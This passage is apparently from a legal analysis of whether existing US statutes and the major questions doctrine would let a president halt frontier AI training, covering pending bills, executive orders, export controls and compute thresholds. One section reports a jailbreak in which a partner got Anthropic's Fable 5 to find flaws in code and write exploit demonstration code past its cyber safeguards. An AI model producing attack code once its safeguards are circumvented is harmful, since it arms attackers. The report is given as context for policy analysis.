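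Under the bill, a provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Even this bill, which was written for emergencies, would thus allow much less than a general halt.

Both sides in a lawsuit over a training halt could cite section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would make that section the only means by which a federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not read any other law as allowing such a restriction unless that law expressly referred to the section. Developers would argue that the sponsors thought the executive needed a new power. The government would argue that the sponsors would not have ruled out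 other powers unless they thought those powers existed. Neither inference is strong, because drafters often add such clauses to prevent disputes, and a bill that hasn't passed shows only what its sponsors want.

The other proposals have made less progress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident involving its models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*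 (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

Congress has not settled the matter since then. In October three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner of Virginia introduced an AI risk management bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the energy costs of data centers rather than training. Ten days later Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. On December 2, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

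### What failed bills prove

In *West Virginia*, Roberts pointed to climate bills that Congress had considered and rejected several times. In *Youngstown*, the steel mill case, Justice Black pointed to a single clear vote in 1947, when Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency. President Truman seized the mills anyway five years later.

Developers have nothing comparable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was less than three months old in early December, and no committee had sent it to the floor. It looks more like the crypto bills, to which Judge Failla gave little weight because Congress was still working on them. All pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but that won't mean Congress voted them down. A 2024 Senate bill on frontier models, which used the 10^26 threshold, also expired with its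 Congress.

This evidence could soon become much stronger. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI to top the party's agenda on "day 1", The Standard reported. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring, and Sanders told NPR he will introduce several AI bills in 2027. If the House or Senate voted down a pause, developers could cite the vote much as Roberts cited the rejected climate bills. Supporters of a halt who force an early vote and lose might therefore weaken the legal case for a later executive order.

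A bill could also pass both houses and be vetoed. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override the President. A court would find a vetoed pause bill hard to interpret. It would show that majorities in Congress wanted a pause, which might help a future president who ordered one, but also that supporters had tried and failed to make it law.

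### What the administration has said about its own power

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary security review of powerful models before release. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Politico had published a nearly identical draft on May 22. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing in May but canceled it after an overnight pressure campaign by figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the President's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump explained that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

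Under the signed order, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a dispute over two months of voluntary access could stop a presidential signing, a compulsory halt with no end date would cause a much larger dispute.

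Both the draft and the signed order contain a disclaimer that matters more for the doctrine. Under it, nothing in the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (preclearance means getting the government's approval before acting). In the signed version, quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, the disclaimer covers the development of new models as well as their release. In the text on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) page, Trump also writes that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

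Developers would use the disclaimer as the tobacco companies used the FDA's old testimony in *Brown & Williamson*. Courts expect officials to know their own powers, so if an administration sets up a voluntary scheme and states that it creates no duty to get approval, a later claim that an old statute plainly lets it stop the same work will look like the discovery of a new power. A halt is also a stronger measure than a licensing rule, since a developer can meet the conditions of a license and carry on. It would be odd for an administration to disclaim the power to require licenses and then find the power to order a halt in the same laws.

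The disclaimer is weaker evidence than the FDA's testimony was, though. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says the order disclaims "any authority" to create licensing requirements, which somewhat overstates its text. Trump declared that this order did not authorize licensing, not that the DPA, IEEPA or ECRA could never do so. Congress also passed tobacco laws in reliance on the FDA's denials, but it has passed nothing about frontier training in reliance on the June order.

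The circumstances also suggest that the choice of a voluntary review was a policy decision, not a legal judgment, since a president may decline to use a power the office has. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the review as a compromise after months of reported debate between officials worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and officials worried about slowing innovation. The Commerce Department's order that took two Anthropic models offline the same month also makes it harder for developers to claim that the administration thought it had no compulsory powers over AI.

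The White House accord of September 29 raises the same issue. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Developers would ask why the President bargained for signatures if he could have issued orders. The government could reasonably answer that officials often seek agreement first even when they have the power to compel, and that an agreement is quicker than a lawsuit. The accord is therefore weaker evidence than the disclaimer, which addresses compulsion directly.

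Neither document stops a president from changing his mind. Sanders told McQue he thinks Trump can be persuaded on AI safety, partly because Trump "changes his mind every day". A later administration could also take a different view. But the Court counted the FDA's denials of authority in earlier decades against the agency, even though it had different leaders by 1996. Officials who want to keep a halt available would do better to say they have decided not to order one than to say they can't.

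### Whether opponents can manufacture controversy

Critics of the doctrine think courts should not count controversy at all. In *The New Major Questions Doctrine*, Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman (2023) object that doing so lets a political party or movement narrow a statute without amending it. If controversy helps make a question major, opponents of a policy can help their lawsuit by creating controversy. The reach of a 1950 law would then depend on political opposition in 2026, and Congress would have to grant the same power again.

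Justice Kagan made a related objection in her dissent in the student loan case. She thought that officials who answer to voters should decide contested policies, and that public controversy was therefore a reason for judges to stay out.

Both objections apply easily to AI. The companies a general halt would stop are rich, some of their executives and investors already fund political groups, and one of them owns a social network. The campaign against the May draft took one night. If the administration had ordered a halt that month, the same people could have produced a national controversy within days, and their lawyers could have cited it in the first court filing.

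The best reply is that courts can consider only evidence that existed before the order and that the challengers did not produce. Recorded votes, bills with sponsors from both parties and officials' earlier statements are hard to invent after the fact, and much of the evidence about AI is of this kind. The people who want a halt have also done as much as its opponents to make it a public issue. Sanders wrote a bill, Ansari wants it at the top of the agenda, and Amodei, whose company a halt would stop, wrote an essay on slowing down. The objection is stronger when an industry attacks an obscure rule that nobody else had noticed.

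This reply addresses the worry about manipulation but doesn't explain why current controversy should matter under Roberts's reasoning. That reasoning depends on what Congress would likely have delegated when it wrote the statute, and a dispute in 2026 is poor evidence of what legislators intended in 1950 or 1977. Current controversy fits better with Gorsuch's reasoning, in which the doctrine reserves contested national choices for today's Congress. A judge who follows Roberts closely should therefore give more weight to the novelty of a halt than to the controversy over it.

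The Supreme Court's record suggests that controversy rarely decides a case. Its two vaccination rulings of January 2022 dealt with the same bitter national argument, yet the government lost one and won the other. A judge who distrusts evidence of controversy could ignore it and still find a general halt major because of the spending it would stop and its lack of precedent.

### Agreement after a disaster

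Controversy seems to be at most one sign of political significance. Suppose that an AI system causes a disaster, and the President orders a general halt with the support of both parties, most of the public and most developers. Far more would depend on that halt than on one ordered today, but it would count as less significant if controversy were the measure. A decision to go to war can also have almost unanimous support and still be one of the most important a country makes.

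Broad agreement would also remove one of the government's excuses for acting without Congress. In March 2020, within weeks of the national emergency, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the pandemic relief law that contained the first eviction ban. When the CDC later continued a ban on its own, the Court held that the decision belonged to Congress. If nearly everyone supported a halt to AI training, Congress could pass one quickly, and a judge would ask why it hadn't.

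Agreement would also help the government in practice, because the doctrine matters only if someone sues, and developers who supported the halt would not. One company could still bring the case, though, and its chance of success would probably rise with time. Judges might be reluctant to suspend the order while the danger was fresh, but a halt with no end date would continue after the alarm had faded. A year later, some developers would want to resume training, foreign competitors would have released better models, and Congress would be arguing about the halt again.

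A disaster would help the government's case more by changing the facts than by changing opinion. If it showed that a particular kind of model had caused a particular harm, officials could tie their order to that harm and to a statute meant to prevent it. That close fit would help the government, as it did in the health worker case, but it would support an order against similar models much better than an order against all frontier training.

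## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. The order lasted 18 days and restricted who could use the models, but not the training of new ones. It is the best real evidence of how an administration might stop a frontier developer under existing law, because officials had to pick a statute, write the order and deal with its effects. It also resembled the single-developer halt, since it named one company, followed a specific finding and ended after the company dealt with the fault.

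### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping cyberattackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave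 the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

Anthropic kept the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", Lutnick wrote, the company had to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times (2026) quoted the letter. The legal definition of a foreign person covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order applied to engineers on work visas in Anthropic's own offices. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

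Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

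### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards) that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

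Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also relayed reports of concern about unauthorized Chinese access. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the account of a China-linked group accessing Mythos came from a single source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

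Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

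Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at the company's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim. The government's version rests mainly on statements by officials and unnamed sources. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

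Who was right about the jailbreak matters little under the major questions doctrine, because a decision can be major even if officials got the facts wrong. The dispute would matter more at the next step. The government won *Biden v. Missouri* partly because its rule closely fitted the statute's purpose, and the June order would fit less closely if competitors' models were found to share the same weakness.

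### The legal tool

Lutnick's order rested on export control law, and it worked in several steps:

1. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces ECRA, the 2018 export control act, through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. One provision of the act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
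3. Under § 744.22(b) of the regulations, BIS can inform an individual company that it needs a license for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.
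4. The license requirement also covers releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, known as deemed exports.
5. The company must then get a license or stop. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to Reuters.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent letters like Lutnick's fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the interim control power Lutnick relied on. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had never before claimed jurisdiction over an AI model as such, as opposed to its weights (the parameters set in training) or source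 code.

The order's geographic scope also fit section 744.22 poorly, because the section concerns a defined set of countries and the order applied to every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A Canadian programmer, for example, needed a license because of a risk that the regulation ties to countries like China and Russia. Government lawyers could have answered that diversion often runs through third countries and that a user's declared nationality proves little online. These points would justify some controls on allied countries, but they are a weak reason for covering all of them.

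Four members of Congress, two from each party, also raised a procedural concern. They asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that § 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. The following month, two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, put forward bills that would give the government a defined power to restrict dangerous models.

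### Whether using a model is an export

The hardest legal question was what Anthropic had been exporting. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the user receives an answer, but the model stays on a server, usually in the United States. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control, and the regulations fit some of them much better than others.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
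|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick named no controlled item that the outputs would help to make or use |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Lutnick's order covered all access. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 against the order, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The software industry has relied widely on these opinions, and they were still on the bureau's website after the order. Harvard Law Review adds that in 2016 BIS said merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing of the technology itself.

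The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Access can in time give away something close to the technology, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities this way. But the regulations exclude finished programs (object code) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. According to Harvard Law Review, it is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for models if it doesn't count for object code.

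Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian and military capability they exist to govern. This is a reasonable account of the law's purpose, but it doesn't show that the law's words cover a chat session. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question without deferring to the department.

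In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needs more authority. That reading goes a little far, since only one chamber had passed the bill and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power they think already exists. The bill would still have been awkward for the government, because the House had voted for the authority that Lutnick assumed five months later.

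### A lawsuit that ended in two weeks

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied and negotiated instead of suing. The known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Explaining the suit, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another developer, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

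Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also relied on a limit in IEEPA that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from presidential control. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown discuss the complaint without mentioning the major questions doctrine. Legion could have added a major questions argument in a later brief, but it dropped its claims days after Lutnick withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (July 7, 2026). No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

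The leading commentators did not raise the doctrine either. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework "at least facially plausible" and the facts murky, and Just Security concentrated on the order's breadth and on why the government had singled out Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) uses "major questions" only in its everyday sense. One likely reason is that the order's critics could argue that a chat session isn't an export under the existing definitions, and a company that wins on that point doesn't need the doctrine. The Ninth Circuit dealt with the contractor minimum wage in the same way.

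How quickly the case ended also suggests why the law may stay unsettled. An administration can issue an order, get the concessions it wants and withdraw the order before a judge rules. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer a deal to a lawsuit. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to cross the White House.

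Rothrock's question about other companies cannot be fully answered, because "is informed" letters are confidential and another developer could receive one without the public knowing. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent any more. In one known case the government got a similar result without an order. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown says a developer limited its launch that day at the government's request. A developer that agrees to a request leaves a court with little to review, so the doctrine offers it no protection.

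### Whether the order was a major question

If Legion had gone on to argue the doctrine, its weakest point would have been the amount of money at stake. Public figures give only a rough upper limit on what the order cost Anthropic. The company's filing for its share sale implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.5 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion over 18 days at the quarter's average rate. Even losing all of that would have been under 5% of the $50 billion in the Supreme Court's eviction case. The true loss must have been far smaller, since customers could switch to the older Claude models, and revenue rose 47% in the following quarter. Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded, so the loss can't be estimated from its share price.

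Customers' losses are harder to estimate. Legion, a plaintiff, called its own harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", but no judge examined the claim. Axios reported that allied countries lost cyber defense capabilities the models had provided. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but three days after launch that number probably includes everyone who could have used the model, not only those who had come to depend on it.

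Based on the action the government took, a judge could reasonably have put the June order closer to the $15 minimum wage for contractors than to anything in the Supreme Court's cases. The wage rule cost employers about $1.7 billion a year, and the Tenth Circuit did not consider it major. The June order also left people with close substitutes, unlike the eviction and vaccination orders.

Lutnick claimed a much larger power. If a foreigner's use of a model on an American server is an export, Commerce can require a license for nearly every commercial AI product in the country and, as Mayer Brown warns, perhaps for much other cloud software. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. Ten days before the letter, the President had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing requirement,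 and developers would have quoted that disclaimer alongside the official's statement.

How far that power reaches depends on which of two standards described by Hoefer the government applies. It could restrict a model only when the model gives adversaries something they can't already get elsewhere, which would make such orders rare. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even one that competitors' models share, which would cover almost every frontier model. Lutnick never said publicly which standard he was applying. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order makes sense only under the broader standard, which would strengthen the argument that the question was major.

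The order's novelty also counts heavily against the government. The letters are an old tool, but BIS had never used one to control the use of a service, and its advisory opinions had pointed against doing so for more than ten years. Those opinions hurt the government's case as the FDA's testimony did in the tobacco case, though less strongly, since Congress did not build later laws on them. The SEC had a stronger position on crypto because it was applying a settled test to a new product, while Commerce had to change its interpretation of what an export is.

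Government lawyers had some answers. Unlike a halt under the DPA's allocation power, the order rested on provisions with built-in limits, which require both a technology essential to national security and an unacceptable risk of diversion. They would also have asked for extra latitude on national security grounds. But the order applied a rule about a few hostile countries to the whole world, which gave a judge little reason to trust those limits.

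A court would probably not have found a major question if it had looked at what Lutnick did, but it might well have found one if it had looked at what his reading of the law allowed. The doctrine would have decided the case only if the judge had first found the government's definition of an export somewhat better than Anthropic's, which the bureau's own opinions made unlikely.

An order against one company also invites a lawsuit over the government's motives. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a California judge found that this was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's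 national security reasons, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. Neither ruling concerned the export order, but they suggest that a developer singled out for a halt would challenge the government's motives as well as its statutory authority, with unpredictable results.

### Using export controls to stop training

The June order did not forbid any training. During the 18 days, Anthropic trained the new filter for Fable 5, and it could have started training a larger model. A training run inside an American data center sends nothing abroad. The letter's phrase "in-country transfer" refers to a transfer inside a single foreign country, not within the United States, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

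Export controls would affect training mainly through staff. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case of controlled technology, and Harvard Law Review likewise says that giving an employee access to them is probably a release. The part of the June order that shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers was therefore the strongest legally. If Commerce required licenses for foreign staff to work with the weights of any new frontier model and then refused to grant them, training would slow at every company that relies on such staff, but it would not stop, because citizens and permanent residents could continue the work. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control could keep out people needed to fix a dangerous model and, in the long run, drive away foreign talent.

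A court would probably scrutinize licensing decisions that officials made in order to stop training. If officials used visa status to decide how fast AI should develop, they would be open to the objection in *Gonzales v. Oregon* that a claimed power is more suspect when it is exercised indirectly.

Commerce could also bar foreign sales of any new model. That would reduce the revenue available to train the next one, but a developer could still train for the American market. IEEPA is no easier to apply to a domestic training run, because it requires a foreign interest. It fits remote access better than ECRA does, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict cloud services to Russia, but its exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers.

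The administration would have to reverse itself to control weights openly. A January 2025 Biden rule put model weights on the control list, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification with technical parameters, so that every developer would know which models it covers. That would remove the secrecy of the June letter and some of its arbitrariness. Under such a classification, a company with no foreign staff on the project and no foreign customers could still train a model of any size.

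## A halt limited to training runs above a compute threshold

Export controls don't affect most domestic training, so a president who wanted to stop the largest runs but not the whole industry would probably choose a compute threshold. The hypothetical threshold halt would block new training runs of more than 10^26 operations for six months, but would allow current runs to finish and existing models to stay in service. The government would argue that such a narrow order can't raise a major question. The EPA made a similar argument after it set its own numerical threshold to limit a very broad power, and it lost.

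### The EPA's 100,000 tons

The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), which concerned two Clean Air Act permit programs for factories, power plants and other fixed sources of pollution. One requires a permit to build or alter a source that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some types of source. The other requires an operating permit for any source that could emit 100 tons a year.

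Those amounts suit pollutants such as soot, but sources emit greenhouse gases in far larger quantities. When the EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit programs now had to cover them too. On that reading, a large hotel, shop or office building might need a permit. The EPA's own estimates showed how far the programs would grow:

| | Existing programs | With greenhouse gases at the statute's numbers |
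|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of running the construction program | $12 million | More than $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of running the operating program | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would also have paid a total of $147 billion for operating permits. The EPA admitted that the programs would have been unrecognizable to the Congress that designed them. The agency therefore required permits based on greenhouse gases alone only from sources that could emit at least 100,000 tons a year, up to a thousand times the statute's thresholds. It said it might lower that threshold at the next stage, but not below 50,000 tons.

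Justice Scalia, writing for five justices on this point, held that an agency can't replace clear numbers in a statute with its own. He also wrote that the EPA's reading would expand its power enormously "without clear congressional authorization". He measured that expansion by the statute's thresholds, which would have covered millions of small sources, rather than by the EPA's threshold of 100,000 tons. According to the government, the additional sources that the EPA meant to cover produced only about 3% of greenhouse gases from fixed sources. Few other cases come as close to striking down a modest action because of the broad power the agency claimed in order to take it.

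Seven justices upheld a narrower rule, letting the EPA require the best available technology for greenhouse gases from sources that already needed a permit because of other pollutants. These sources produced about 83% of the emissions, so the rule the Court upheld covered far more pollution than the one it rejected. Scalia reasoned that the EPA would be "moderately increasing the demands" on companies it already regulated. He also noted that the agency had long been unable to use that requirement to order a fundamental redesign of a plant.

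Government lawyers defending a threshold halt could distinguish the part of the case that the EPA lost. The three statutes a president would most likely use (the DPA, IEEPA and ECRA) contain no number for computing power, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would not rewrite one. Scalia accepted that agencies have discretion where a statute is silent, and that the EPA could set minimum amounts of a pollutant where Congress had set none. But he wrote that the agency had to justify its choice on proper grounds, so officials would need a better reason for 10^26 than its use in an earlier order.

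The other parts of the decision are less helpful to them. A compute threshold can only limit a power that the statute already grants. If the DPA's allocation power doesn't let the President forbid a training run, it doesn't let him forbid only the five largest. Developers also don't need a federal permit to train a model, so the government could not present a halt as a moderate new demand on companies it already regulates.

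### The reporting rule at 10^26

The federal government has applied a compute threshold to training runs before, but only to require reports. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that this definition depends on subjective judgments about a model. The order therefore set a simple interim test for the reporting duty, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It told the Commerce Department to replace this with its own test and keep that test updated.

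In January 2024 BIS, the department's export control bureau, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as possible developers of such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter any run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months, and then answer questions within 30 days about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The rule also covered very large computing clusters.

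BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, reporting would cost the whole industry about $1 million a year. The reporting requirement would not be a major question under any plausible measure of economic significance.

BIS based the reporting requirement on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the President demand information to administer the act and to study whether American industry can support national defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know who was developing them and how reliable they were. The reports were meant partly to show whether the government should act "to stimulate development" of such models. Developers challenging a halt under the DPA would quote that passage,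 because in 2024 the government cited the act as a reason to help the defense industry obtain advanced models, and a halt would delay those models.

Critics thought even the reports went too far. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that the government can use the information power only for the act's purposes, chiefly securing goods needed for national defense. Presidents have used the act to obtain ventilators and rare earth minerals, but she writes that AI is not in short supply. She also thinks the order's focus on the most computationally intensive models suggests that officials were preparing future regulation rather than protecting supply.

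Mehra then raises the major questions doctrine. She acknowledges that specific dollar amounts are not readily available, and relies instead on the cost of specialized staff, possible delays to new products and the 694 AI bills that legislators in 45 states introduced in 2024.

Mehra's argument about the DPA's purpose is better than her argument about the major questions doctrine. State bills on every kind of AI are weak evidence that a quarterly report is important, and BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours suggests that the reporting burden was trivial. BIS answered part of the purpose argument by tying each group of questions to the defense industry. But section 705 covers only information. To stop a training run, the President would need another part of the act, and Mehra's point that presidents have used the act to secure supplies would count for much more against a ban than against a reporting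 requirement.

No court tested the reporting duty. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, although many rules that the order had called for stayed in place until agencies could rescind them. The government can therefore cite one earlier use of the DPA with a compute threshold, which lasted about fifteen months. That helps it answer the charge that nobody had connected the act with training runs, but it doesn't show that the act lets a president stop them.

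### How many runs a threshold would catch

An exact count of models trained above the threshold is impossible because developers have not published the training compute of the closed models (those whose weights the public can't download) they released in 2026. When BIS proposed its rule in 2024, it cited data from the research group Epoch AI to show that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but that is almost certainly no longer true.

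Figures in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, allow a rough update. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Belfield also cites an Epoch estimate that a run ten thousand times larger would be possible by 2030. That implies growth of a little under fourfold a year, close to Heim and Koessler's figure.

If the largest runs grew at that pace, they passed 10^26 around the middle of 2024 and 10^27 early in 2026, and would now be about 3 × 10^27. A threshold of 10^26 would then catch runs a thirtieth the size of the largest. A threshold of 10^27 would let developers keep training models as large as the biggest of 2025. The actual runs may be smaller than these extrapolations, because the 2030 estimate is of what companies could build.

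Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If the five large American developers each start one or two a year, a six-month halt would block between two and five runs. If all 15 companies in BIS's highest estimate started runs at the same rate, the halt would block up to 15. A threshold of 10^27 operations would probably still affect the five large developers but few others.

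Belfield's rate may be too low for 2026. Anthropic alone released new models in June and September, though the public doesn't know which of them came from a new pre-training run.

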